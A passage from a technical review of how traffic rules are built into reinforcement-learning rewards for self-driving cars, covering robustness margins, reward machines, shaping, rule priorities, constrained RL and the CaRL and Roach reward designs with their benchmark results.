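| Smoothed robustness, β = 1 | −1.17 | −1.34 | −0.39 |
| Smoothed robustness, β = 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.72 |
| Average margin | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

With β = 1, the roomy drive scores better than the tight one, but the lawful drive now has a negative score, so the sign no longer shows whether the car followed the rule. With β = 5, the sign is correct again, but the roomy drive's advantage over the tight one shrinks to about 0.00002, which is too small to affect learning.

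The average margin gives the three drives different scores but ranks them in the wrong order. The roomy drive breaks the rule yet scores higher than the lawful one, because its 6 metres at the start raise the average enough to offset the later breach.

Li, Vasile and Belta mention earlier work that used this smooth approximation in Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the return of each available action. Q-learning needs a reward at every step, which the exact minimum cannot provide. But maximising ρ_β for a single drive is the same as minimising the sum of the terms e^(−βm), so the learner can receive one term as a penalty at each step. With β = 1, the penalties for the roomy drive are 0.002, 0.14, 2.72 and 0.37, and most of the total comes from the step where the breach occurs. When outcomes are random, the two objectives can favour different policies, because averaging logarithms is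 not the same as taking the logarithm of an average.

### Rule margins at every step: the Munich curriculum study

Peiss, Wohlgemuth and colleagues (2023), in *Graph-Based Autonomous Driving with Traffic-Rule-Enhanced Curriculum Learning*, gave the learner a robustness value at every step, similar to the last row of the table. They used three German motorway rules: safe distance, no unnecessary braking and the speed limit. They scaled each value to between −1 and 1 and gave it to the policy both as an input and, multiplied by 0.02, as a reward.

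The policy controlled steering and acceleration in 19,366 six-second scenarios from highD, with 10% held back for testing. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, so they did not brake or make room for the learner. Reaching the goal earned 4 points, and a collision brought a penalty of up to 4. Either one ended the episode. In the final stage of training, a car with perfect values on all three rules could collect 9 points over 150 steps before discounting, more than twice the reward for reaching the goal. Actual totals were probably much lower, since Lin and colleagues found that margins scaled in a similar way were mostly close to zero.

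To train the policy, Peiss and colleagues used two curricula, each a series of increasingly difficult tasks. One allowed at most 1 other vehicle at first, then 10, 20 and 30. The other had full traffic from the start and added driving requirements in stages. They ran each curriculum with and without the rule signals, and also trained baselines on the final task alone.

The curriculum mainly sped up the early stages. With full traffic, the policy reached a positive average reward about 6,000 episodes before its baseline did, but it ended with a similar reward and slightly more collisions. Adding the rule signals helped the car reach its goal in the final stage of both curricula and reduced fluctuations when the task changed. In the full-traffic curriculum, the car also left the road less often but collided slightly more often.

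Peiss and colleagues study traffic-rule rewards but, oddly, do not report how often the cars broke the rules, and they show the final success and collision rates only in charts. They also added the reward and the extra inputs at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated. A policy that received the three values as inputs but was not rewarded for them would have been a useful baseline.

### A critic that looks beyond the planner's horizon

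Many RL algorithms train an actor network, which chooses actions, together with a critic network, which estimates the return the actor will collect from a given state. Huang and colleagues replaced the actor with a conventional motion planner and trained the critic on rule robustness. The planner proposes paths covering the next two seconds and picks the one with the lowest cost. That cost includes the negative of the critic's estimate for the states along the path.

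This is meant to help with breaches that become unavoidable before the planner can detect them. If a car is overtaking a long lorry and a no-overtaking sign lies ahead, every two-second path may be lawful until it is too late to return to the right lane. A critic that has learned how such situations end should assign a low value to the left lane before then.

Huang and colleagues used 100 highD scenarios and inserted a sign into each, since the recordings had none. They trained separately on three rules, for 20,000 steps each: the safe-distance rule, the rule about faster traffic to the left, and the no-overtaking rule. The reward combined robustness (weight 10) and progress (weight 8). The progress term was necessary because, with robustness alone, the critic's estimate fell as the car approached its destination and had fewer steps left to collect reward.

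The baseline was the same planner with the current robustness in place of the critic's estimate. In a scene with the sign at 300 metres, the baseline's score began to fall at 250 metres and the critic's at about 230. The critic's estimate also fell earlier in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car on the left needs more time to move over. But the network's input included signs up to 100 metres ahead, while the baseline detected them only from 50 metres, so some or all of the extra 20 metres could come from the longer detection range rather than learning.

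For the safe-distance rule, the critic's estimates eventually explained about 90% of the variance in the actual returns, which measures how well the critic predicts rather than how well the car drives. During the same training, the average reward for that rule fell from about 300 to 150, which Huang and colleagues attribute to possible overfitting. For the rule about traffic to the left, the estimates remained unstable. The remaining evidence is maps of the critic's values in individual scenes. Without a count of rule violations for both planners, readers can't tell whether the critic made the car follow the rules better.

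### A reward machine for "stop, then go"

At a stop sign, a driver has to stop before the line and then go. A reward that depends only on the current situation cannot enforce this, because a car crossing the line at 2 metres per second has the same position and speed whether it stopped first or slowed down and rolled through.

A reward machine solves this by storing the relevant part of the history. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) defines it as a finite set of states with a starting state, one or more terminal states, and two functions. Both functions take the machine's current state and the predicates that are true now. One returns the next state and the other the reward. For the stop sign, three states are enough: "approaching", "stopped" and "past the line", which is terminal.

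| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | The car stands still just before the line | Stopped | 0 |
| Approaching | The car crosses the line | Past the line | −1 |
| Stopped | The car crosses the line | Past the line | 1 |
| Approaching or stopped | Anything else | No change | 0 |

The policy needs the machine's state as an input too. A car moving at 1 metre per second just before the stop line should brake if it has not stopped yet and accelerate if it has. With the machine's state included, the next state and reward depend only on the present situation and action, so standard RL algorithms work again.

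Because the machine's rules are known, the learner can also learn more from each drive. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a method that computes, after every action, what the same movement would have earned from each of the machine's states. If a car rolls over the line without stopping, the learner records the actual reward of −1 and also that the same crossing would have earned 1 after a stop. This speeds up learning, and the method still converges to the best policy when combined with Q-learning.

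The machine works correctly only if its predicates are accurate. A single false reading of "stands still" moves it to "stopped", and a car that then rolls across the line receives a reward of 1 instead of −1. The car must also compute the predicates whenever it drives, whereas a step penalty is needed only during training. The reward doesn't depend on the size of the breach, so crossing the line at walking pace gets the same penalty as crossing it at 50 km/h.

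Longer rules and tasks need automata with more states, and the learner has to deal with every combination of automaton state and situation. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kantaros and Wang, 2024), a 50-by-50 grid has 2,500 positions, and combining it with a seven-state automaton produces 17,500 states.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

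The stop-sign machine gives no reward until the car crosses the line, so a learner that starts with random actions may take a long time to learn to stop and then go. Rewarding the stop itself might help, but a reward of 0.2 for each step at a standstill makes it optimal never to leave. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, standing still forever has a return of 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, while stopping for one step and then going has a return of 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1.

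Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the learner moves from s to s′. Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the additions sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where T is the number of steps. If the potential is zero in every terminal state, only −Φ(s₀) remains. No action can change the starting state, so the extra rewards shift the return of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Li, Vasile and Belta cite the 1999 paper that established this, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

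In the stop-sign machine, let Φ be 0.5 for "stopped" and 0 for the other two states. Stopping then adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward. Each further step at the line subtracts 0.05, and crossing it subtracts 0.5. If the car stops and then crosses on the next step, the discounted total of these changes is 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. If it waits one step longer, the total is still 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.81 × 0.5 = 0. The learner therefore gets an immediate reward for stopping but gains nothing by staying longer.

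The guarantee holds only if the shaping term uses the same γ as the return and the potential depends only on the state, which here includes the machine's state. It covers the best policy, not the one the learner reaches after limited training. Shaping also preserves any faults in the original reward.

### Exploration guided by the specification

Kantaros and Wang warn that other kinds of added reward can worsen policies for the original task and can undermine guarantees about the probability of satisfying a formula. They therefore leave the reward unchanged and change how the learner explores.

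The method first translates the formula into an automaton and counts how many transitions separate each state from an accepting one. A car approaching a stop sign is two transitions from satisfying the rule, and one transition away after it has stopped. Most learners explore by sometimes taking a random action. This method replaces some of those random actions with the action most likely to cause the next useful transition, such as braking before the line. The learner estimates which action that is from its experience so far, and the share of guided actions falls to zero over time.

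In grid worlds, the method began to find policies with a nonzero chance of success within a few hundred episodes. Random exploration usually caught up after a few thousand episodes on problems with fewer than 10,000 combined states, but stayed well behind on larger ones. The shortest route through the automaton can be a poor guide, because a step that is short in the automaton may be physically difficult.

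In *Mission-driven Exploration for Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Task Specifications*, Wang, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to neural networks and a simulated wheeled robot. Before RL began, they used shortest paths on a 12-by-12 grid to train a separate network to suggest actions that lead towards a given location. They compared their method with three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC), which had the same automaton, reward and total training time. Each figure is the share of 120 starting positions from which the robot succeeded.

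| Task | Guided, training environments | Guided, new environments | Best standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three regions among 10–12 obstacles | 72.5% | 63% | Almost 0% |
| Visit four regions, one of them only after another | 70.8% | 62.5% | 22.5% |
| Visit two regions in order and keep revisiting two others | 88.3% | 42.5% | 0% |

SAC did best on an easier task with three regions and only 3 to 5 obstacles. The guided learner also had information the others lacked, because the shortest paths already showed how to get around the obstacles. Even so, the zeros show that a learner can learn almost nothing from a reward that describes the task correctly if it rarely or never reaches the states that earn the reward.

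### Goals without finite-sample guarantees

Better exploration can reduce the training a learner needs, but for some goals nobody can say in advance how much will be enough. The usual standard, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, requires a number of samples, fixed in advance from the size of the problem, after which the policy is very likely to be close to the best one. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that every finite-horizon LTL formula is learnable in this sense and no infinite-horizon formula is. A formula has a finite horizon if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is true, as with "keep the gap for the next 150 steps" but not "always keep the gap".

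Their proof constructs two families of environments for each infinite-horizon formula. The idea can be seen in a simpler case, where a car must choose one of two lanes for an endless drive. In the first lane it never breaks the gap rule, and in the second it has a small probability p of breaking it at each step. However small p is, the car in the second lane will almost certainly break the rule eventually, so the first lane succeeds with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. The learner can tell the lanes apart only by seeing the rule broken, which takes about 1/p steps on average. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no number of steps fixed in advance is enough.

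A finite horizon removes the problem because very rare breaches stop mattering. If the probability of a breach at each step is p, the probability of a breach over 150 steps is at most 150p. A developer who can accept a 1% chance of a breach can therefore ignore any p below 1 in 15,000, and can calculate beforehand how many steps are needed to detect a larger p.

Discounting has a similar effect, because rewards much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead hardly affect the return. In the Munich study, γ was 0.99 and a step lasted 0.04 seconds, so this effective horizon was about four seconds. But discounting also changes the objective, so a policy that delays a breach can score better than one that is more likely to avoid it altogether.

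Kantaros and Wang mention rewards and discount factors that other researchers have designed so that maximizing return also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. The 2021 result implies that none of these designs can have a PAC guarantee for infinite-horizon formulas. The convergence result for reward machines doesn't contradict this, because it assumes unlimited training.

The result doesn't mean that learning fails in every environment, and a developer who knows that p is never below some value can again calculate a sufficient number of steps. In practice, experiments use finite episodes. Wang and colleagues' last task requires the robot to revisit two regions forever, but a run counted as successful if it reached the accepting states at least twice within 500 steps without violating the formula.

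## Weighing rules against each other and against progress

A broken-down van blocks a lane separated from oncoming traffic by a solid line, which drivers may not normally cross. A car behind the van can obey the rule and wait, or cross the line and get past. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin et al., 2024) points out that German traffic rules make an exception for this case. If a learner is penalized for every crossing, the training signal omits that exception, and whether the learner passes the van depends on how the designer has combined the penalty with the reward for progress.

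Halder and colleagues use a similar scene to compare five plans. They grade each plan's violation of three requirements, where 0 means that the plan meets the requirement:

| Plan | Collision | Progress | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C: pass without returning, and go furthest | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D: stay in lane and make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 |
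| E: stay in lane and hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Most people would choose A. The four common ways to make a program choose it too are a weighted sum, a priority order, a limit on breaches, and ending the episode.

### Weighted sums

The simplest method multiplies each violation by a weight, adds the results, and picks the plan with the lowest total. If all three weights are 1, the totals are 2 for plan A, 3 for B, 4 for C, and 5 each for D and E, so the method picks A. Suppose the designer then raises the lane weight to 5 to stop the car from drifting over the line on ordinary roads. Plan A's total rises to 6, and the lowest total is now 5, shared by waiting behind the vehicle and hitting it. A larger collision weight can fix this, but it may upset the balance between rules in another scene. Halder and colleagues describe weights as highly dependent on the scenario and prone to misinterpretation.

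Some compromises also can't be selected with any choice of weights. Suppose three plans have lane and progress penalties of (0, 5), (3, 3) and (5, 0). With weights of 1 and 1, their totals are 5, 6 and 5. With any other weights that add up to 2, the middle plan's total is still 6 and one of the others has a total below 5, so a designer who wants the middle plan can't get it by tuning the weights.

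Despite these problems, weighted sums are the usual choice in RL because they produce the single number that standard algorithms need.

### Priority orders and rulebooks

A priority order compares plans on the most important requirement first and uses the next one only to break ties. With collision first, progress second and lane third, the order from best to worst is A, B, C, D, E. Nobody has to decide how many metres over the line are as bad as a collision. The choice of order still matters, because if the lane comes before progress, plan D wins and the car waits for the tow truck.

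Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced rulebooks in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification Using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order in which two rules can have equal rank or no ranking between them. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranking rule on which it does better. Designers can leave rules unranked when nobody knows how to rank them, but the car may then have to choose between plans that the rulebook cannot compare.

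A strict order can also give too much weight to tiny differences. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one plan has costs of 3.005 and 100 on two requirements, and another has costs of 3.006 and 2. The first plan wins by 0.001 on the first requirement, although it does far worse on the second. They address this by sorting violations into a few levels, so that driving 0.5 or 1 km/h too fast counts the same and driving 10 km/h too fast counts as worse.

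With a fixed number of levels, a single number can represent the whole order. In the example, the lane has levels 0 to 3, progress has 0 to 6 and collision has 0 or 1. The number

32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

always respects the priorities, because even the worst lane violation adds less than one level of progress, and the worst progress and lane violations together add less than a collision. The plans A to E get 5, 6, 7, 20 and 48.

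This works for the planner that Halder and colleagues built, which compares plans with known outcomes. It does not work as an RL reward, because an RL algorithm maximises an average over uncertain outcomes. Suppose an attempt to pass has a penalty of 5 if it succeeds and 48 if it ends in a crash, while waiting has a penalty of 20. A learner that minimises the average penalty would attempt to pass whenever the probability of a crash is below 35%, even though avoiding collisions has top priority. Applying the strict order to the probability of a collision makes the learner too cautious, because the policy with the lowest probability is usually to stay parked.

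### Limits on breaches

Constrained RL treats a rule as a limit. The algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected return J_R(π) among those whose expected amount of rule-breaking J_C(π) is at most d. A standard way to solve this uses the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of rule-breaking. Training alternates between two steps:

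1. Improve the policy as in ordinary RL, with λ times the amount of rule-breaking subtracted from the reward.
2. Measure the policy's average rule-breaking and set λ to λ + α · (J_C − d), or to zero if the result is negative. The step size α controls how fast the price changes.

The price therefore rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare.

Suppose the limit is an average of 3 metres over the line per drive, and a vehicle blocks the lane in one drive out of ten. Passing it takes 30 metres over the line and earns 60 points, or 2 points per metre. On the other nine drives, the car can cut corners for 10 metres, which saves a little time and earns 0.1 points per metre. With a penalty of zero, the policy does both and averages 12 metres per drive. With α = 0.02, the penalty then rises to 0.02 × (12 − 3) = 0.18 points per metre. That is more than cutting corners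 earns but less than passing the vehicle earns, so the policy stops cutting corners and still passes the vehicle. The average falls to 3 metres, and the penalty stops changing.

The algorithm has found a suitable penalty without manual tuning, but the result depends on how often lanes are blocked. If a lane is blocked in one drive out of five, lawful passing alone averages 6 metres per drive. The penalty then climbs towards 2 points per metre, and the policy starts to wait behind about half of the broken-down vehicles. The limit restricts only the average amount of rule-breaking, whereas the legal exception depends entirely on when it happens. The policy can also exceed the limit during training, and λ may swing back and forth instead of settling.

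### Ending the episode

Stopping the drive after a serious breach requires no penalty weight, but how much reward the learner loses depends on when the breach happens. If the full route is worth 100 points, the learner loses 70 points for a collision after 30% of the route and only 2 for one after 98%.

Ending the episode when a rule is broken suits rules without exceptions. If crossing a solid line ended the episode, the learner would have no reason to pass the van, because passing would earn no more than waiting behind it. The method also works only when the learner has reward to lose. A learner that mostly collects penalties has an incentive to break the rule early to end the drive.

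### A lower price near an obstacle

Bogdoll and colleagues combined a priority order with a weighted sum. They built 1,000 scenarios in CARLA, each with an 80-metre path and an object that blocks the lane, and used 800 of them for training. The policy received a 128 × 128 pixel image of the scene from above. The reward for each step was

r = r_finish + r_speed · l + ρ₁ · r_collision · c_col + ρ₁ρ₂ · r_lane · l · c_lane + ρ₁ρ₂ · r_road · l,

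where l is the distance travelled in that step. Finishing earned 60 points if the car was back in its lane and 10 if it was not. The speed term was −1 outside the range of 10 to 50 km/h. The collision, lane and road terms were −1 when the car broke the respective rule and 0 otherwise. The factors c_col and c_lane were fixed and allowed further tuning.

The coefficients ρ₁ and ρ₂ set the priorities. Both are 1 on an ordinary road. When the car approaches an obstacle, ρ₂ falls to 0.1, which cuts the penalties for leaving the lane or the road to a tenth but leaves the collision penalty unchanged.

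Bogdoll and colleagues give no value for c_lane, so the effect of this cut has to be illustrated with an assumed one. Suppose crossing the line costs 3 points per metre and passing the obstacle takes 30 metres:

| | Full weight | One tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing in the correct lane | 60 | 60 |
| 30 metres over the line | −90 | −9 |
| Total | −30 | 51 |

A car that stops behind the obstacle scores 0 from then on, because the speed penalty is multiplied by the distance travelled. So stopping is better than passing at full weight, but passing is much better at one tenth. If c_lane were 1, however, passing would score 30 points even at full weight. Reducing the weight to one tenth changes the best decision only if the full-weight penalty for crossing is more than 2 points per metre.

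The experiments compared policies that chose acceleration and steering directly with policies that chose a sideways offset, which a program used to compute a smooth path. The learning algorithms were DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model, and Rainbow, which doesn't use one. With direct control, both algorithms did poorly, and adding the rulebook made no clear difference. DreamerV3 did much better when it chose offsets, and better still when it also had the rulebook.

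A plausible reason is that getting around an obstacle with direct control takes a long series of correct steering and acceleration choices. A learner that almost never gets past the obstacle doesn't benefit from a smaller penalty for crossing. With paths, one choice of offset covers most of the manoeuvre. DreamerV3 also did well with paths at full weight, so passing was probably already worthwhile in many scenarios and the lower weight mainly made it more attractive.

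Bogdoll and colleagues measured how far the cars got and whether they finished in the right lane. Neither measure counts rule breaches, so the results show that a smaller penalty for crossing the line helped cars get past obstacles, but not how well the cars kept to their lane when nothing was in the way. None of the policies succeeded every time, and most failures came from returning to the lane too early. The scenario definition also includes no oncoming traffic, the main danger in crossing a solid line.

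The simulator's ground truth triggered the change in weights. This is fine for training in simulation, where the program has data on every obstacle, and the trained policy has to recognise obstacles from the image anyway. On recorded drives, a detector would have to trigger the change, and each false alarm would teach the policy that crossing the line on a clear road carries little penalty. Every further exception also needs its own trigger. The master's thesis behind this work, *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Qin, 2023), lists the rulebook's scalability and its effectiveness at higher speeds as limitations.

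### Eight checks for a reward function

Bogdoll and colleagues chose the values in their reward through a small set of experiments. This is normal practice, but Knox and colleagues treat it as a warning sign. They developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on RL for driving, ten of which they examined in detail.

| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
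|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19 papers shaped their rewards |
| 2. Wrong preferences | A clearly worse drive has a higher return | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | An undesirable habit increases the return | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
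| 5. Missing attributes | The reward ignores something important, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms charge for the same damage, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusts the reward until the policy drives well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the step length or the conditions for ending an episode | 9 of 10 papers |

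Failing any of the first four checks means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the other four only suggests that it may.

The shaping rewards in these papers encouraged the car to stay near the centre of the lane, avoid changing lanes, pass other vehicles and steer straight. Each is usually good advice, but there are exceptions. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined in detail had this guarantee.

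A designer who adjusts the weights by trial and error until one algorithm drives well after a short training run has fitted the reward to that algorithm and that run. The same weights may work badly with longer training or another algorithm, and a comparison between algorithms will favour the one used for tuning.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all terms in money as one way to make the weights less arbitrary. Some figures already exist. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million. Obeying the law is harder to price, because the penalties come as fines, lost time and sometimes prison, and do not include the cost to other people.

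### How much risk a reward accepts

The third check tests whether a reward function puts a reasonable price on collisions. It compares a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. The calculation has four steps:

1. Work out the returns of the three outcomes, G_success, G_crash and G_parked.
2. Find the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return: G_parked = p · G_success + (1 − p) · G_crash.
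3. Divide p by 1 − p to get the number of successful drives per crash.
4. Add 0.5, because the crashed car also covered half the route, and multiply by the length of the route.

The result is the number of kilometres per collision above which driving earns a higher expected reward than staying parked. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre drive earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway earns −900. Then p is 0.9, which means nine successful drives per crash. Including the half-finished drive, the result is 9.5 × 10 = 95 kilometres. A policy that crashes every 100 kilometres therefore scores higher than one that never drives, even though a crash loses nine times as many points as a successful drive earns.

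For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision. The shortest distance was for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. They calculated it by multiplying the collision risk for all drivers of that age by 37, an estimate of the effect of a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions they could test would favour driving with a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drivers. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world standards do not apply to it.

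A realistic safety standard requires large penalties. If a car should drive only when it can average 100,000 kilometres between collisions, the penalty for a crash on the 10-kilometre route has to be about a million points, or 10,000 times the reward for finishing. A policy that still crashes on most drives would learn from such a reward never to move. Many designers keep the penalty low for this reason, but Knox and colleagues argue that they should solve the problem in training instead, for example by starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves.

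### Progress multiplied by penalties

Jaeger and colleagues tried to avoid most of the weights. The reward for each step in CaRL is

r_t = RC_t · ∏ p_t − T.

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completed in this step, so a whole drive can earn at most 100 points. Each factor p_t is 1 if the car keeps a certain rule and lower if it doesn't. T is a penalty for certain breaches that end the episode. In CARLA, the rules are:

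- Speed limit: the factor falls from 1 to 0 as the car goes from 0 to 8 km/h over the limit.
- Lane centre: the factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking, except at intersections.
- Pavement or oncoming lane: the factor is 0.
- Time to collision: the factor is 0.5 if the car would hit something within a second at its current speed.
- Comfort: the factor falls to as low as 0.5, depending on how many of six limits on acceleration and similar quantities the car exceeds.
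- End of the episode: this follows a collision, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, or being stuck for 90 seconds. T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the rest.

Multiplication handles some trade-offs correctly without tuning. Where the limit is 30 km/h, a car doing 34 makes 13% more progress per second than one doing 30, but its factor is 0.5, so it earns little more than half the reward. With these factors, speeding reduces the reward per second at any limit above 8 km/h.

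This reward also handles a blocked lane without a special trigger. The car earns nothing while it is in the oncoming lane. If it needs 30 metres of a one-kilometre route to pass a van at the halfway point, it loses about 3 points and can still collect the other 47. If it waits behind the van, it gets nothing more. Crossing the line for the same distance on a clear road loses the same 3 points and gains nothing, so the policy has a reason to cross only when something is in the way. However, this reward does not distinguish a solid line from a broken one.

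Multiplying progress by penalties doesn't punish a stationary car at the moment of a breach, because the car has no progress to lose. Jaeger and colleagues address this by keeping the time-to-collision and comfort penalties in force for 500 steps after a breach.

CaRL's reward also fails the second of the eight checks, at least in CARLA. A car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that the learner isn't punished for starting to drive. They could argue that a complete drive without any breach still earns the highest return. This is a good argument if the policy gets close to that optimum. But if the policy cannot avoid every collision, the ranking of imperfect drives matters, and this ranking encourages it to keep driving.

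Something similar happened on nuPlan. Simulations there always last 15 seconds, and once a car had finished its route, it could not gain or lose any more reward. The policies drove aggressively and did less to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues added a bonus for every step without a terminal breach, worth up to 60 of the 100 points. With the bonus, a car that stands still for the whole simulation gets 60 points and one that crashes halfway through both the route and the simulation gets 49.6, so standing still now correctly ranks above crashing.

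### Waiting at a green light

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with that of Roach, a popular RL policy for CARLA from 2021. Some cars trained with Roach's reward learned to stay stopped at green lights. Roach's reward uses hand-written rules to compute a desired speed, position and orientation at every step, and it is higher the closer the car is to them.

A simplified example with assumed numbers shows how a car can earn more reward by waiting than by driving. Suppose the car earns 1 point per second for matching the desired speed, which is zero at a red light, and the light is red for 50 seconds and green for 10. A car that never leaves the light collects 50 points per minute. A perfect driver collects 60, but a beginner that often drives at the wrong speed may collect only 40 and also risks a collision. The beginner therefore does better by staying through the green light. It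 has to score lower for a while before it can discover that driving earns more, which makes waiting a local optimum.

After about 2 million training samples, Jaeger and colleagues saw a car waiting at a green light. Many training runs later stopped doing this, but traces of the behaviour remained. One fully trained policy still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before a green light and sped up again after it, presumably because slowing down improved its chances of catching the next red light. CaRL's reward removes this loophole because a stationary car gets no reward at any light.

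### Batch size and the amount of training

A reward with fewer hints is harder to learn from. The two rewards therefore did best under different training settings. The mini-batch size is the number of samples that the algorithm averages over for each update of the network. The table shows mean CARLA driving scores over five training runs:

| Mini-batch size | Roach reward | CaRL reward |
|---|---|---|
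| 256 | 34 | 21 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 38 |

At the usual batch size of 256, the detailed Roach reward was better. At 1,024, policies trained with it did not drive at all on many routes, which earned them good rewards for position and orientation. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more samples removes random variation that helps the learner escape such a local optimum, but they did not test this explanation separately.

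Large batches matter because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. CaRL scored 64 with 300 million samples and a mini-batch size of 16,384, while a version with the same design scored 31 with 10 million samples and a mini-batch size of 1,024. Jaeger and colleagues also report a 42-point lead over Roach, but CaRL used 300 million samples and Roach used 10 million, with a smaller field of view and less suitable training settings. The fairest comparison of the rewards themselves is between their best scores in the table, 38 and 34, and the runs varied by 3 and 7 points.

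On the same CARLA benchmark, PlanT, a policy trained by imitation, scored 2 points lower than CaRL. PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules, scored 73. PDM-Lite has an unrealistic advantage because it receives the type of each dangerous scenario and uses special rules for some of them. It also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4 km/h.

On nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL with 500 million samples. The scores below run from 0 to 100:

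| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| IDM planner (programmed rule) | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (best imitation-based planner) | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| PDM-Closed (programmed rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL with a reward tuned to nuPlan | 93.9 | 93.1 |

CaRL's lead over the imitation-based planner was small in replayed traffic and large in reactive traffic, perhaps partly because CaRL trained in both kinds of traffic and had practiced with the simulated drivers used in the test, while the imitation-based planner learned from recordings.

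The last row is a counterexample to the case against weighted sums. For this version, Jaeger and colleagues added up progress, time to collision, speed and comfort with the same weights as the nuPlan score, and doubled the training to a billion samples. It beat PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic, although the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the extra training. In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same kind of reward made driving worse because policies converged on not moving. Standing still has less advantage on nuPlan, because the car starts at the human driver's speed and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops.

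All the CaRL policies used exact information about the road and other vehicles instead of camera images, and none drove a real car. Neither the nuPlan score nor CaRL's reward for nuPlan covered red lights and stop signs, which the recorded human drivers regularly appear to run, partly because of labeling errors. CaRL's high nuPlan scores are therefore no evidence that it obeys these two rules.

### Outcomes, methods and legal duties

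Knox and colleagues summarise the advice of two standard textbooks as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Roach is evidence for this advice, since its reward prescribed a speed at every moment and cars trained on it learned to wait at green lights. Jaeger and colleagues adopt this principle for CaRL.

Traffic rules fit this principle badly because many prescribe methods. A driver has to stop at a stop sign even if the road is empty, and keep right even if nobody wants to overtake. These rules exist to prevent collisions and keep traffic moving, so applying the principle strictly would mean rewarding safe arrival and dropping the rules. Knox and colleagues even count penalties for entering the oncoming lane as shaping.

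One reply is that obeying the law can itself be an outcome of a drive. Whether a car ran a stop sign matters to the passenger who gets the fine and to other drivers who rely on cars to stop. Knox and colleagues themselves list obeying the law among the things a driving reward should measure. On this view, the reward should penalize running a stop sign but not braking later than some recommended point, because no law sets that point.

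The distinction is less clear in practice. CaRL's lane-centre factor prescribes a method, since no general rule requires a car to drive exactly in the middle of its lane. Jaeger and colleagues included it because without it the policy learned to drive but didn't keep to lanes. On nuPlan's more realistic roads, they had to allow half a metre of deviation, because parked cars can make the middle of the lane the wrong place to drive.

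If the reward is meant to measure the legal outcome, it should penalise a crossing only if it is unlawful. Passing the broken-down van is lawful, but the reward of Bogdoll and colleagues still applies a tenth of the normal penalty. This reduced penalty is a form of reward shaping that encourages the car to return to its lane quickly. A designer who wants to know whether the policy obeys the law should therefore count unlawful crossings separately.

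## Adding rules to policies trained on demonstrations

CaRL learned to drive and to obey rules from the same reward. A policy trained on recordings can already follow a road, so it mainly needs correcting in situations where the recorded drivers broke a rule or rarely had to apply it. Developers can add a rule loss to the imitation loss, train the network to predict facts that the rule depends on, or reinforce the best-scoring of several actions that the policy proposes.

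### Passing gradients through a formula

Imitation learning adjusts a network using gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. A rule can be included in the same calculation if its margin varies smoothly with the predicted path. The margin's gradient then gives the direction to move each point of the path to increase the margin, and how to change the weights to produce that movement. An RL algorithm receives only the score, so it has to find this direction by trying different actions.

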